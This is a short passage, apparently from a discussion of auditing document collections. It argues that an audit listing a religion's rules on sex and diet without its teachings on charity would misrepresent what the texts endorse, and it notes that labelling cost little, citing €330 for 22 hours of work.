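The auditor would have to decide which teachings to include. A list that covered a religion's rules on sex and diet but not its teachings on charity would give a misleading picture of what its texts endorse. Cost is probably not the main obstacle, since one of the two people who labelled the political documents earned €330 for 22 hours of work.
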